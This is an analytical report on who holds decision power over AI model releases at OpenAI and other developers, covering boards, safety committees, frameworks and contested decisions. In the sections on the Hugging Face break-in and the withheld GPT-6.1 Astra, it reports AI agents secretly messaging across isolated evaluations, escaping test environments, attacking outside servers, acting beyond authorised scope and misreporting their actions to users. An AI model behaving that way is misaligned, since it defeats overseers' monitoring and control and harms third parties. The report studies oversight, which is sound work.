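The restructuring agreements gave OpenAI one year, until late October 2026, to find a director besides Kolter who would serve only on the Foundation's board. Delaware's terms require at least two such directors, including Kolter, and Christiano appears to fill the gap. The California Attorney General asked for "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides the chair, but the memorandum doesn't define "current". If it means someone who was already a director in October 2025, Christiano doesn't count, and one of the old directors still had to leave the commercial board. If it means anyone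 who is a director when the deadline arrives, Christiano counts.

It defines an independent director but lets the commercial board apply the test. David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards in July 2026, and each runs a company that OpenAI features on its website as a customer. These ties don't show that either of them would favour a hasty release, but outsiders learn little from the label "independent" unless they know what standard the board used.

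Directors who serve on both boards must take yearly training on their separate duties, given by the commercial company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. The training may help a conscientious director remember which role they are acting in, but it cannot remove the conflict between the two roles.

### What a share offering would change

On the day OpenAI announced its new structure, Altman told reporters that a stock-market listing was "the most likely path" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). By September 2026, reports put the offering in 2027 or sooner. A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's right to appoint directors, because the memorandum has no clause that ends Class N when the company goes public.

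Some of the protections depend on which shares OpenAI sells. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to create or issue shares "entitled to vote on the election of directors". Class B shares are exempt in some cases, including when the company issues them for an acquisition or "similar transaction", which a public offering doesn't seem to be. Still, the exemption suggests that Class B shares carry some vote on directors, which is odd if only the Foundation can appoint them. Readers can check this before an offering in the certificate of incorporation, the company's founding charter.

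The Foundation must give the Attorney General 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or to a charter amendment that materially weakens Class N. A notice that omits material facts doesn't count as filed. The Attorney General can also hire experts to review the transaction at the Foundation's expense. These terms make it much harder to change control or weaken Class N quietly, but the company could still do either if the Foundation agreed.

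The bigger effect of a listing would probably be indirect. New shares would dilute the Foundation's stake, making the two-thirds vote to remove directors easier to reach. But small investors often don't vote, which would make removal harder if the rule counts all shares rather than votes cast. Before listing, OpenAI could also ask the Foundation to loosen the contract behind the committee's approval right. The Foundation's directors would decide on that request, and most of them are also directors of OpenAI.

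### Finding the verb in a safety policy

OpenAI's safety policies are easier to change than these agreements, and their verbs need closer reading. A practical test is to ask what the company would have to do to break a commitment. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, OpenAI requires a safety review before a model can advance to the next stage. But its determinations "may be reviewed with" the Safety Advisory Group, so OpenAI could comply without ever consulting the group.

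The same test gives very different results for other clauses:

| Wording | Source | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Determinations "may be reviewed with" the advisory group | OpenAI, November 2026 | Nothing |
| OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts | OpenAI, May 2026 | Nothing |
| The committee "provides oversight" of leadership's decisions | OpenAI, April 2025 | Perhaps keeping the committee wholly ignorant of them |
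| Material policy updates "will be presented" to the committee | OpenAI, May 2026 | Hiding an update; ignoring the committee's objection would not break it |
| The Foundation's "sole power" to appoint directors | California Attorney General | Anyone else appointing one |
| The committee's authority to "require mitigation measures" | California Attorney General | Releasing a model after the committee ordered a halt |

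Permissive wording can have an innocent explanation. OpenAI makes many small determinations about its models, and sending them all to the advisory group would overload it. A tighter rule would list the determinations that must go to the group and leave the rest to staff.

Comparing single sentences from different versions of a policy can also mislead. OpenAI's board had a veto in 2023, and an appendix to the 2025 framework still lets it reverse a decision, although the main text says only that the committee "provides oversight". Changes to the thresholds did more to increase management's discretion. Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI could not release a model that still scored above "medium" risk after safeguards. Under the 2025 rules, it can release a highly capable model if the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

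The new rule shifts power from whoever scored the model to whoever judges what is sufficient, which in the end is leadership. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided overall risk does not increase. Management would presumably also judge whether that condition is met.

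### Two frameworks, one of them enforceable

When OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026, it kept the *Preparedness Framework*, which it says "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). The newer document is less informative about who decides. Under it, a model with acceptable risk "may be approved" for further development and internal use, but OpenAI does not name the person who approves it.

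Not For Private Gain calls the newer framework a "watered-down version" and lists what is missing. The *Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to stop developing a model once it reaches the most dangerous level of capability, and the newer text has no such rule. The older framework also covers models that OpenAI uses internally, whereas the newer one deals mainly with models it has released. In the newer framework, the advisory group loses its explicit responsibility for judging thresholds and safeguards.

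The criticism has force because OpenAI can face penalties under California's law if it breaks the newer, weaker framework, while the rule naming the chief executive as the person who approves releases rests on OpenAI's own policy. OpenAI could fairly reply that it never meant the legal document to replace the *Preparedness Framework*, but that doesn't help an outsider who wants to hold the company to the fuller version.

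The newer framework adds requirements that OpenAI publish a record of material changes within 30 days and reassess the framework at least once a year. For European purposes, it also has the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides its models in the EU, oversee the risks. This involves a third board, alongside the Foundation's and the commercial company's, but the framework doesn't give the Irish directors an explicit power to refuse a model. Staff from the advisory group, the security and legal teams and senior management may propose changes to the framework, and the legal department runs the process. The committee sees material changes "for oversight" but has no stated right to reject them.

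Gaps in a policy also give power to whoever fills them. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* contained no specific safeguards for models at Critical, its highest capability level. The company planned to update the framework before any model reached that level, but had not done so when it rated Astra Critical for cyberattacks. It then listed protections such as isolated testing and tighter network access. These may have been sensible, but the committee had no earlier rule specifying which protections to require.

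### How the other developers assign the decision

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect directors because it alone holds a special class of shares. When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it said that the Trust would gradually gain the power to fill a majority of board seats, and that the trustees would choose their own successors. The trustees are not directors, so Anthropic avoids the overlap that weakens the OpenAI Foundation, but they have no committee that can halt a release.

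The rules for changing the Trust are its weakest point. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and that the required share would rise as the Trust gained power. It didn't give the percentages in that announcement. At OpenAI, by contrast, only the Foundation can give up its Class N stock. If Anthropic sells shares to the public, the new shareholders might count towards the supermajority, depending on what votes their shares carry.

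Individual releases fall under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework. In version 2.2, from May 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision together and had to inform the board and the Trust before going ahead. The same two executives proposed changes to the policy, and the board approved the changes after consulting the Trust. Anthropic replaced this text with version 3.0 in February 2026, so the 2025 version is evidence only of who held the decision before then.

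The February 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework required one or more company councils to approve the response plan when a model came close to a dangerous capability. Google named three councils as examples, so an outsider cannot be sure which of them would decide in a given case.

Meta's February 2025 framework allowed a leadership team to ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the release. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, controls a majority of the shareholder votes and can replace the directors, so a new board committee there would work under different conditions from one at OpenAI. In its August 2025 framework, Elon Musk's xAI made particular employees "risk owners", but an employee could easily be responsible for a risk without having the right to stop a launch.

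| Decision | Who proposes | Who approves | Who can block or undo it | Who can change the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases a model | Staff report; the advisory group recommends | Chief executive or a delegate | The committee can order a halt and may have to approve first; the board can reverse | OpenAI, for its framework; the Foundation's board, for the committee's powers, after notifying California |
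| OpenAI's commercial company gets a director | The memorandum names nobody | Foundation's board | The Foundation, or two-thirds of shareholders within limits, can remove the director | The company, with the Foundation's approval and 21 days' notice to California |
| Anthropic gets a director for one of the Trust's seats | The trustees | The trustees | The trustees can remove the director | A large enough supermajority of shareholders can do so without the trustees |
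| Anthropic releases a model (version 2.2, 2025) | Staff report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, through its general authority over management | The board, after consulting the Trust |
| Google DeepMind responds to a dangerous capability (February 2025) | Safety staff | One or more company councils | The same councils | Google |
| Meta releases a model (February 2025) | Research and product teams | A leadership team | The same team | Meta |

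The companies differ most in the last column. Google and Meta can each rewrite their release rules without outside approval. OpenAI can do the same with its framework, but it must notify a state official before the committee loses power. This difference in formal authority exists because OpenAI began as a charity and needed the attorneys general not to object to its restructuring.

### Where the written record runs out

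Documents show little about what the people with authority knew. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by its agents to a cyber evaluation but advised that it did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. The break-in at Hugging Face followed. The committee's written remit covered safety practices in development throughout those weeks, but the public documents don't show whether anyone told its members about the warnings, and Not For Private Gain could not find out either.

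Charters, agreements and safety policies also don't show whether anyone has used the powers they grant. The group rated the committee's approval right "presumed compliant" because OpenAI had disclosed nothing about the contract. The committee has formally asked for delays, but the public knows this only because Kolter said so under oath. The memorandum requires OpenAI to publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, but the report doesn't have to mention any committee decisions.

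The effects of governance rules are even harder to establish from their text. When Astra approached the Critical level in August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training and evaluation work. Under the published rules, either the committee or the chief executive could have brought about the pause, so the rules alone don't show who did.

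## What boards and committees have done when a decision was contested

If the rules let both a committee and a chief executive stop a model, only specific decisions can show which of them actually does. Contested or urgent decisions are the most useful, because people who hold power only on paper tend to lose them. Most of the known cases come from OpenAI. In the earliest, in November 2023, the board used its strongest power and removed the chief executive, Sam Altman.

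### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the whole organisation and could hire, assess and dismiss its chief executive. On 17 November four of its six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. He was reinstated five days later. Three of the four left the board, including Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who had been a director since 2018, according to Piedmont Exedra.

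Evidence of what the directors knew came out mostly in the spring of 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four, said he had been thinking about his concerns over Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Toner testified that a pattern of behaviour, rather than any single act, led to the dismissal. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial live, noted that Toner had learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter. Toner said this had not surprised her, because she was used to the board "not being very informed about things", and that she had concluded Altman was not motivated to help it oversee him. McCauley said the directors did not have "a high degree of confidence that we were informed", according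 to Courthouse News.

The directors were in the position of the uninformed overseer in Aghion and Tirole's model, but instead of continuing to approve management's proposals, they tried to replace the manager. They lost, even though their formal right to do so was never in much doubt.

OpenAI's directors lost the dispute over firing Altman because they could choose who ran the company but couldn't make anyone work there. Within three days of the firing, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the directors resigned. Microsoft had offered Altman a job and said it would take the others too. OpenAI's staff had real authority both because they knew more than the board and because they could all leave together.

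Many OpenAI employees also had money at stake. They were expecting to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and a collapse would have ended it. Lopatto and Field (2026) reported live from the trial that Josh Achiam, who joined OpenAI as a safety researcher in 2017, had sold more than $10 million of shares and still held millions of dollars' worth. We can't tell from this why he or anyone else took a side in 2023, and loyalty to Altman or anger at a badly explained decision may have mattered just as much.

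Microsoft had more influence over OpenAI than its formal rights gave it. One of its executives testified that some of OpenAI's transactions needed Microsoft's approval, but that Microsoft had no majority on the board. Lopatto and Field noted that Microsoft had supplied more than 90% of the initial investment. Neither the approval right nor the investment gave it a vote on the chief executive. Its influence came from the jobs it offered and the computing power it supplied.

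The directors' threat to hold firm was weak even judged only by OpenAI's mission, because staff who left would have built the same systems at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no say. In principle, a board whose only duty was to the mission could have let them go and kept a much smaller OpenAI. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at the company, agreed under cross-examination that commercial AI products need huge amounts of computing power, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission", Piedmont Exedra reported.

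The directors also struggled to explain themselves. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, testified that Altman had "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth, and her conversations with directors had contributed to their decision. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* quotes Toner's deposition, in which she said Murati did not want to tell her own team about this. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner was explaining her own defeat, so her account needs some caution. If she is right, the board had evidence that might have persuaded some employees, but the person who could best have presented it stayed quiet.

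This single attempt therefore doesn't settle whether a board can dismiss a popular chief executive at a company whose staff can easily find work elsewhere. It may be impossible whatever the charter allows, or a board that had given its reasons and lined up an accepted successor might have succeeded. The dispute was also not about a particular model. WilmerHale, the law firm that the new board hired to review the events, attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust rather than concerns about product safety.

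The OpenAI Foundation can still remove the commercial company's directors, and the 2025 agreements did not make it harder for staff to leave. A smaller power, such as asking for two more weeks of testing, may be easier for a committee to use, because it threatens nobody's job and the staff who would have to wait may agree with the request.

### Two formal delays out of an unknown number of reviews

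Until May 2026, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether its Safety and Security Committee had ever used its power to request a delay to a model release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that it could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", but declined to say whether it had done so because its proceedings were confidential (*Who is Zico Kolter?*, carried in The Independent).

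Kolter answered the question under oath six months later, at the Musk trial. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes the transcript for 12 May, in which he said "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that "many other times" the committee had asked for information or more data before its final review, which had also ended up delaying the model. He said there had been no pushback.

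If the testimony is accurate, the committee is not a rubber stamp in the strict sense. How often it intervenes is much less certain, because OpenAI has not published how many releases it had reviewed. Suppose there had been 20. Exactly two formal requests would then be about five times as likely from a committee that steps in once in ten cases as from one that steps in once in fifty. If there had been 60, the comparison flips, and the committee that steps in once in fifty becomes more than five times as likely. (Both figures assume that each decision is independent of the others.)

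The delays caused by requests for data may be better evidence than the two formal delays, because they suggest that members wanted to know more than management had volunteered. Kolter's account also bears on whether a release needs the committee's approval or can go ahead unless the committee objects, which OpenAI's agreement with California leaves unclear. If a release needed only the absence of an objection, an unanswered question would not delay it. Management seems to have waited for the answer and the review. It may have felt obliged to, or it may have been careful or polite. If it waited only out of politeness, it could stop doing so when a rival is about to launch.

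"No pushback" could mean that managers accepted the committee's authority, that they had already planned the delay, or that the committee asked only for what it expected to get. Friedrich's argument that one real reversal reveals a good deal of hidden influence depends on management having badly wanted what was stopped. A delay that Altman had fought and lost would have been far more convincing, but Kolter's testimony describes no such delay. Kolter also did not say how long the delays lasted or what changed in the models before release.

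Kolter also had reasons to present the committee well, since he chairs it and evidence that the nonprofit still oversees the business helped OpenAI's defence. But he testified under oath and gave a number that someone with access to the minutes could check. The jury sided with OpenAI (KTVU, *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, 2026), and Musk said he planned to appeal, though the verdict on his claims did not establish how the committee works.

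A tally of reviews also omits any model that reached users without one. According to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, Campbell described a model that went into use before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board, an internal review group, had assessed it. She did not think the model posed a huge risk, but she objected because the company needed to "set strong precedents" while the stakes were low. The group she described is made up of staff, unlike Kolter's committee, but a committee can be bypassed in the same way, and its voting record would not show it.

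Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose in its annual report when and how the committee had required safeguards or delayed a release. Even the names of the two models would help a lot, because outsiders could compare their launch dates with what OpenAI had told customers and with what competitors released in the same weeks.

### The warnings before the break-in at Hugging Face

Kolter testified on 12 May. OpenAI researchers later said that agents in the company's evaluations, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had been exchanging messages since that day. His account of the committee's record therefore predates the most severe test of oversight at OpenAI, which took place inside the company before any release was due for review.

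In May, an OpenAI team noticed that agents working on separate tasks were communicating, but it did not understand the significance. OpenAI said that in late May it saw models escaping their test environment and let the evaluation run, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Both warnings came well before 27 June, when OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to an evaluation but advised that it need not stop. The company resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, after the server crash.

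The break-in happened on the weekend after the evaluations resumed. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and only after that did OpenAI connect the break-in to its own models.

No public account names the person who let the evaluations continue. The responders, who were employees, appear to have made the decision in June, and nothing published suggests that they referred it to the Safety Advisory Group or the chief executive. OpenAI's published rules describe in detail who approves a release, but not who may stop an evaluation. In practice, then, whoever was handling the problem that day decided, and the evaluation kept running unless that person saw a reason to stop it. The responders also had less information than they might have had. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI's system for monitoring models' written reasoning was not running on these evaluations.

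Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were, and a company that runs thousands of tests must see a lot of odd behaviour that comes to nothing. For these reasons, the team in May is easier to excuse than the responders in June, who already knew that the activity came from the evaluation but misjudged how serious it was.

Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the Safety and Security Committee heard about any of this. OpenAI's long posts of 18 August and 1 September describe the company's response to the incident but not what the committee knew beforehand. California's lawsuit may eventually produce an answer, which matters because each possibility points to a different fault. If nobody told the members, the fault lies in what management reports to them, and they never had a chance to use their formal power. If they received a reassuring summary, whoever wrote it in effect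 made the decision. If they knew what the responders knew and did nothing, more information would not have helped.

OpenAI has said the committee will oversee its investigation of the incident. The committee is a natural choice for this, but its members can hardly be neutral about whether it should have acted in June.

The most concrete change in decision rights after the incident concerned staff. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitors that look for signs of unauthorised access, data theft and similar activity. A likely breach of an important security boundary triggers a page to the safety, security and research teams, who "are expected to pause the activity" if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The teams now need a reason to let an evaluation continue, whereas in June a responder needed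 a reason to stop one. For decisions that must be made within an hour, this change probably matters more than any committee that meets every few weeks.

Fortune (2026) wrote that the procedures call for the teams to pause the run immediately, but OpenAI wrote only that it expects them to. OpenAI also calls this its "current implementation" and doesn't specify who may overrule a pause, who allows the work to resume, or whether anyone informs the committee. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, so managers will have a constant reason to cut it back. An auditor could test the rule fairly easily by comparing the time of each alert with the time the run stopped.

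### Did OpenAI break up its preparedness team?

OpenAI's overseers depend on staff who test models for dangerous capabilities, and the company reorganised those staff the same summer. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, and that existing teams had taken over the work. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, but the newspaper did not withdraw its report.

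OpenAI does not dispute that senior staff in different teams now lead the work on different risks, as Constantin noted when adding the company's denial to an article based on the report. The company said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The two accounts mainly disagree over whether that arrangement still counts as a team. Constantin's original article, for which the outlet had not sought OpenAI's comment, concluded that no single team now had a complete view of the risks.

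Whether this matters for governance depends on who now prepares the evidence for a release. Kolter told the jury in May that, among OpenAI's safety groups, the preparedness team dealt with the *Preparedness Framework*, according to Lopatto and Field. One team that sees every result can notice that a model is close to several thresholds at once, while specialists who sit with the researchers building a model may learn of a problem sooner. Both arrangements can work, but in the new one the specialists' findings all go to a single executive, so the advisory group and the committee depend more on what that person passes on.

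Neither account identifies who decided on the change or states whether the committee knew beforehand. The published rules don't appear to give the committee a say in it. Management can rearrange the staff who supply the committee's information without changing its formal authority, so a company could keep every promise about a committee's powers and still leave its members less well informed.

OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as head of preparedness in February 2026. Knowing whether he still has that job and who works for him would be more useful than arguing about the word "disbanded". It would also help to compare who wrote the safety reports for Astra, the model OpenAI released in September, with who wrote them for earlier models.

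### Pauses that nobody in particular decided

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI repeatedly stopped or slowed its own work, at what it described as great cost. These decisions went against its short-term commercial interest, so they are good cases for finding out whose judgment prevailed. Axios suggested in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that this might be the first time a leading AI developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) covers the pauses and the restart of training in August. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, Associated Press, 2026) covers the pause in September and the model that OpenAI then withheld.

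| When (2026) | What OpenAI did | How the decision is described |
|---|---|---|
| Right after the July incident | Stopped its most capable models from running in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet | "we paused" |
| 7 August | Slowed work on Astra until it had suitable safeguards | A step that the company's framework required |
| Announced 18 August | Paused training by trial and reward for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold | "we temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" |
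| 28 August | Restarted the large run | "we restarted", once new requirements were in place |
| Late September | Paused training of its most advanced models | To resume "only when we are confident" of further safeguards |
| 28 September | Held back GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | The model "didn't quite meet the bar" |

None of these descriptions names a person or body that made the decision. Executives did speak for the company. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, discussed the August measures with Fortune, and Jain explained why OpenAI was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain said that the model fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on reporting to users what it had done. But explaining a decision doesn't mean having made it, and a head of safety would probably be the spokesperson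 no matter who had decided.

The written rules suggest that Altman, or someone he named, decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, but there are at least two other possibilities. Beaumont attributed the delay to concerns "voiced by its researchers", so the staff who test models may have declined to propose this one for release, in which case nobody higher up had to refuse it. Or the Safety and Security Committee may have asked for more data, as Kolter said it had often done before. The committee kept those earlier delays confidential until he testified, so the fact that the September announcement didn't mention it is weak evidence that it wasn't involved.

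Outside pressure also makes it harder to tell how much influence the committee had. OpenAI announced the delay the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington, and shortly after disclosing that its agents had visited government websites without authorisation. Its leaders had by then endorsed a slowdown across the industry. The delay could have come from a strong committee, or from a chief executive who expected hard questions from the government.

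The delay is still evidence about the outcome. It is more persuasive than the creation of a new committee because OpenAI gave up a planned October release of a model that had improved in at least one respect. Jain said the model was more persistent on difficult tasks. It is unknown whether the same executives would have delayed it a year earlier, or whether a different chief executive would have delayed it under today's rules. If a different chief executive would have released it on schedule, then OpenAI was careful because Altman chose to be, and he could choose differently next time.

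The restart on 28 August may be a better test of oversight than any of the pauses, because stopping after an embarrassing incident is relatively easy, but someone has to declare the danger dealt with before training can resume. OpenAI set the new requirements, judged that it had met them and resumed the run. In Fama and Jensen's terms, the same organisation proposed, approved and monitored the decision, unless the Foundation's committee took part in a way the company didn't mention. OpenAI paused training again about four weeks later, which could mean that the August requirements had been too weak or that the company had become quicker to stop. The dated, signed approval document for the restart would show who accepted the risk.

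Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI credit for a "seemingly unilateral" decision but argued that a private company should not be the one to make it. Better internal governance would only partly answer this objection. The committee belongs to OpenAI's own parent organisation, so even if it had ordered the delay, the public would have been relying on directors it did not choose. But a committee with real authority would at least keep a safe outcome from depending on one executive's view of the risk.

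### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

The decision at Anthropic was whether to keep a safety commitment. The company had pledged to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outran its safeguards, whether or not its competitors also paused. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, removed that unilateral pledge.

If Anthropic followed the procedure in version 2.2, executives proposed the new text, the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust had a chance to comment, and the board then approved it. The procedure doesn't establish how much influence the board or the trustees had. Management could meet its duty to consult either by sending the trustees a finished draft or by working with them for months, and in both cases the board could approve the text over their objection.

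The Trust should be best suited to decisions like this one, because a policy revision, unlike a release planned for next week, leaves time for trustees to make their views known and for the directors they elected to consider them. If the trustees opposed the change and the board adopted it anyway, the Trust has less influence than its voting power suggests. If they agreed with it, the Trust may be working as designed, and the trustees accepted the argument that a company gains little safety by stopping alone while others continue. In that case, objections to the new policy would not be evidence that the Trust lacks influence.

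The dates of the consultation, the draft the trustees first saw and any change they obtained would help to tell these situations apart. A dissenting vote on the board would be especially informative if it came from a director the Trust had elected. A statement that the board approved the policy would add very little, because the rule already required board approval.

The case also shows a limit of judging oversight by whether a company obeys its rules. An outsider who checks Anthropic's conduct after February against the new policy may find perfect compliance, even though that policy no longer contains the most demanding promise. The equivalent step at OpenAI would be the update to its *Preparedness Framework* that the company promised in August. At both companies, the people bound by the existing rules also propose the new ones.

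### How these cases became public

Six cases are a small sample, and five of them come from one company. The sample also includes only cases that became public, so disagreements that a committee settled or lost quietly are missing. Musk's lawsuit produced the testimony about 2023 and about the committee's delays. Hugging Face reported the attack on its systems before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. The press reported the news about the preparedness team and GPT-6.1 Astra before OpenAI confirmed anything.

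The gaps probably distort the picture in both directions. Open fights and accidents attract attention, so a board that usually gets its way in private would look weaker than it is. Companies announce the releases they delay but seldom disclose that they overruled someone who wanted a delay, which would make oversight look stronger. A reader who relied only on OpenAI's posts would find a series of careful choices and no case in which a safety objection failed.

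Almost everyone who described these events had a stake in them. Toner and McCauley were defending a decision that cost them their seats, and Musk's lawyers chose which parts of McCauley's testimony to play. Not For Private Gain had opposed OpenAI's restructuring before assessing the results. OpenAI wrote the main account of its own failure in July. Such sources are most credible when they admit something that hurts them, as OpenAI did when it acknowledged that it saw its models escape in May and let the evaluation run. Kolter's account of two formal requests helped his side, but he could have been asked to prove it. Without the lawsuit, the public would probably still have only his refusal, in November 2025, to say whether the committee had ever delayed a model.

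## What testimony, whistleblowers and state investigators can bring out

In November 2025, Zico Kolter refused to say whether his committee had ever delayed a model. He answered six months later because he was on a witness stand. A court can order people to appear and punish them for refusing to answer or for lying. Shareholders, state officials and employees can also bring out facts that a developer would rather keep private, but they differ greatly in what they can demand and how much of it becomes public.

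| Source | What it can compel | What usually reaches the public |
|---|---|---|
| A party to a lawsuit | Documents and sworn testimony relevant to the claims | Whatever the lawyers use in open court or in unsealed filings |
| A shareholder of a Delaware company | Mainly minutes and papers that went to the board | Nothing, unless the shareholder then sues |
| The Attorneys General, under the restructuring agreements | Meetings, notice of certain changes, experts | What their offices choose to release |
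| A state or federal investigator | Documents and testimony, if necessary with a court's help | Little before a complaint, settlement or report |
| An employee | Nothing | Whatever the employee will risk telling |

### What the Musk trial added about the nonprofit

Elon Musk's suit accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose, so lawyers on both sides had reason to ask what the nonprofit did. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". That description is hard to reconcile with the 2025 agreement with California, under which the nonprofit appoints the company's directors and its committee can halt a release.

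The phrase could fairly describe how the Foundation's own staff spend their time, since it had hired people to give grants and had no publicly known safety staff. It is also a few words from a long examination in which lawyers chose the questions. Still, a chair who thought of the nonprofit mainly as the company's overseer would probably have described it differently. Taylor's answer is therefore moderately good evidence of how OpenAI's leadership sees the Foundation. It is much weaker evidence about the Safety and Security Committee, which Kolter described under oath as a working body.

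The trial had limits as a source. It ended before the break-in at Hugging Face, and it concerned OpenAI's history and structure, so nobody had to explain how the company supervises its internal tests. It also depended on a plaintiff with a competing AI company and the money to litigate. California's Attorney General had declined to join Musk's lawsuit because the office did not see how it served the state's public interest, according to Tong's April 2025 Reuters report, *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Much of the sworn evidence about OpenAI's board therefore exists only because a private rival sued without the state's support.

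Sworn testimony can also be used to check claims made in other lawsuits. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed for a man who blames ChatGPT for nearly causing his death, says OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman "over safety concerns". Helen Toner testified that the board fired him over a pattern of behaviour. The complaint also says Ilya Sutskever spent a year documenting Altman's lying, but at the trial Sutskever said he had thought about his concerns for about a year. The complaint's allegation that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing into one week may be true, but it needs separate proof.

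### Records that shareholders can inspect

OpenAI's commercial company is a Delaware corporation, and Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets shareholders inspect a company's books and records without first suing over any wrongdoing. Shareholders must have a proper purpose, and investigating possible mismanagement counts as one. They need only show a credible basis for the suspicion, meaning some evidence that wrongdoing may have happened, not proof.

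In 2025 Delaware narrowed the range of company records that shareholders can normally get. It now includes the charter and bylaws, minutes of board and committee meetings, materials given to directors for their decisions, and directors' independence questionnaires, but mostly excludes emails and internal messages. The available records are still useful for studying oversight. Minutes and board materials could show whether directors discussed a model before its launch and what information they had, and the questionnaires could show how the board assessed the independence of directors whose own companies are OpenAI's customers.

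The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, which has no shareholders, so a shareholder's demand to inspect the commercial company's records would reach the committee's papers only if the company's own board had also received them. Private companies also sometimes ask employees to waive inspection rights when they receive shares, and can usually insist that anyone who sees the records keeps them confidential.

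Under the same section, directors have a wider right than shareholders and may examine any records for a purpose reasonably related to their position. Kolter and Paul Christiano, the two members of the Foundation's board least involved in running the business, lack this right because they are not directors of the commercial company. The Foundation's right as a shareholder and Kolter's right to the board's regular papers are both narrower.

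### The duty to watch critical risks

Shareholders often ask for minutes because they are considering a claim that directors failed to oversee the company. Such claims are named after *Caremark*, a 1996 Delaware decision about a health-care company that had paid about $250 million after an investigation into payments for patient referrals. The judge wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system that brings them the information they need. He added that only a sustained or systematic failure would make them liable, and that this was possibly the hardest kind of corporate-law claim to win.

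*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that a claim against directors for failing to oversee a company could survive a motion to dismiss. Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. A shareholder obtained the board's records and found no sign of a committee responsible for food safety, a regular time to discuss it or a rule that managers must report on it. Managers had received worrying test results, but the minutes did not show that they had told the board. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed, holding that directors themselves must make a good-faith effort to monitor a risk critical to the business, even if managers deal with regulators.

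The parallel with an AI developer is close, because a company whose models can break into other companies' systems can hardly treat containing them as a side issue. OpenAI's directors would presumably answer that, unlike Blue Bell, OpenAI has a safety committee that meets. A plaintiff would then have to show that the directors had no way of hearing about internal tests, or that they knew about the warnings in May and June 2026 and consciously did nothing. The second argument would be hard to make if nobody had told the directors about the warnings.

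The duty therefore gives outsiders some leverage over whether information reaches the board but almost none over what the board does with it. Directors can satisfy it with a sincere effort and still approve everything. Since *Marchand*, company lawyers also have good reason to make sure the minutes regularly mention safety, so a line recording that "the committee discussed model risks" is weaker evidence of oversight now than it would have been before 2019. Any damages go to the company, since shareholders bring these claims on its behalf, so a third party whose servers OpenAI's agents attacked would have to sue on other grounds.

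### What the Attorneys General can ask for without suing

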